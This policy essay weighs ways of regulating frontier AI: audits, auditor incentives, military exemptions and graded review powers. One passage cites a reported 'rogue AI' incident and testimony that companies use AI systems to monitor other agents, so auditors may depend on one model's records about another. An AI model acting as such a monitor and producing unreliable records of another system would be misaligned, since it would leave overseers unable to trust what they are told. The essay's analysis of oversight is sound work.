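Under ordinary regulation, companies can prepare for published rules, courts can correct a regulator's mistakes, and independent auditors can check what companies claim. If frontier AI can be governed this way, a government can reduce the danger without giving officials unchecked power. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it can, because companies can develop and release models under limits that outsiders can verify and audit. California is an early trial, and Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

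Slowness is the most visible weakness of ordinary regulation. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI three years ago, and Senator John Hickenlooper admits to "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV. Audits may also fall behind, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

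Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. According to Reuters, Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face intrusion. At a hearing Hawley chaired, Chris Painter of METR said that agents work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on records that one model made about another. Hawley favors product liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful but compensates victims only after they are harmed.

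Letting AI companies pay their own auditors creates another problem. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and an agency that refused a top rating could lose the customer to a competitor. Scholl expects AI companies to choose quick and cheap auditors in the same way. This forecast rests on an analogy, but the same incentive exists wherever a company picks and pays its own auditor, as it may under the White House accord. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

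Ordinary regulation rarely covers military use. The EU's AI Act excludes it, and most American proposals for auditing companies concern commercial models. Khlaaf and West warn that company secrecy and military classification together leave almost no outsider able to tell how well a model works in war. Treating AI as a security matter does not solve this by itself, because the agency that wants to use a model may also be the one that evaluates it.

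### Combining the two

Several proposals are meant to combine the speed and classified knowledge of security agencies with the rules and appeals of ordinary law. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers. Critics would expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that capture has already happened, with no institution to resist it, because the June order allowed one company's untested claim to determine what happened to another's product.

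De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. In June, officials could have told Anthropic to switch off some cyber functions while it repaired the flaw, and most customers would have kept their service.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Strongest power | Limit on that power |
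|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's agency | A new federal body | Emergency measures in proportion to the problem | Legal safeguards against capture |
| De Mooy's standards | Government reviewers | Restriction under existing law | Deadline, written reasons and appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | Suspension of a company's AI development | Only for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
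| Senate talks, September 2026 | Government auditors | Blocking a model's release | Challenge in federal court |

The details of the FRONTIER Act come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the details of the Senate talks come from Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

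The June response would probably have been less damaging if officials had had graded powers, but using such powers requires measuring how serious a flaw is. An official who cannot tell a minor flaw from a grave one has no basis for choosing between imposing a condition and ordering a shutdown, and may choose whichever is politically safer.

Examiners inside laboratories could supply better evidence, because an examiner who can read internal messages and run tests depends much less on what a company chooses to disclose. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to watch the work. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline of 30 November would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block unsafe models.

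Federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks before 2008 and did not prevent the financial crisis, which is a reason for caution about relying on examiners for AI. Examiners can come to share the outlook of the people they see every day, and they usually keep their findings confidential, so the public may not learn more even when the government does. Qualified examiners would also be scarce, since nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway. None of these proposals has yet been tried on frontier models, so their predicted benefits are untested.

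The proposals also need a rule for when reviewers miss a deadline. De Mooy's proposal and Gottheimer's bill for compulsory NSA review would both let the company release its model. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. American drug regulation has the opposite default, so a company cannot sell a new medicine until officials approve it, even if they are late.
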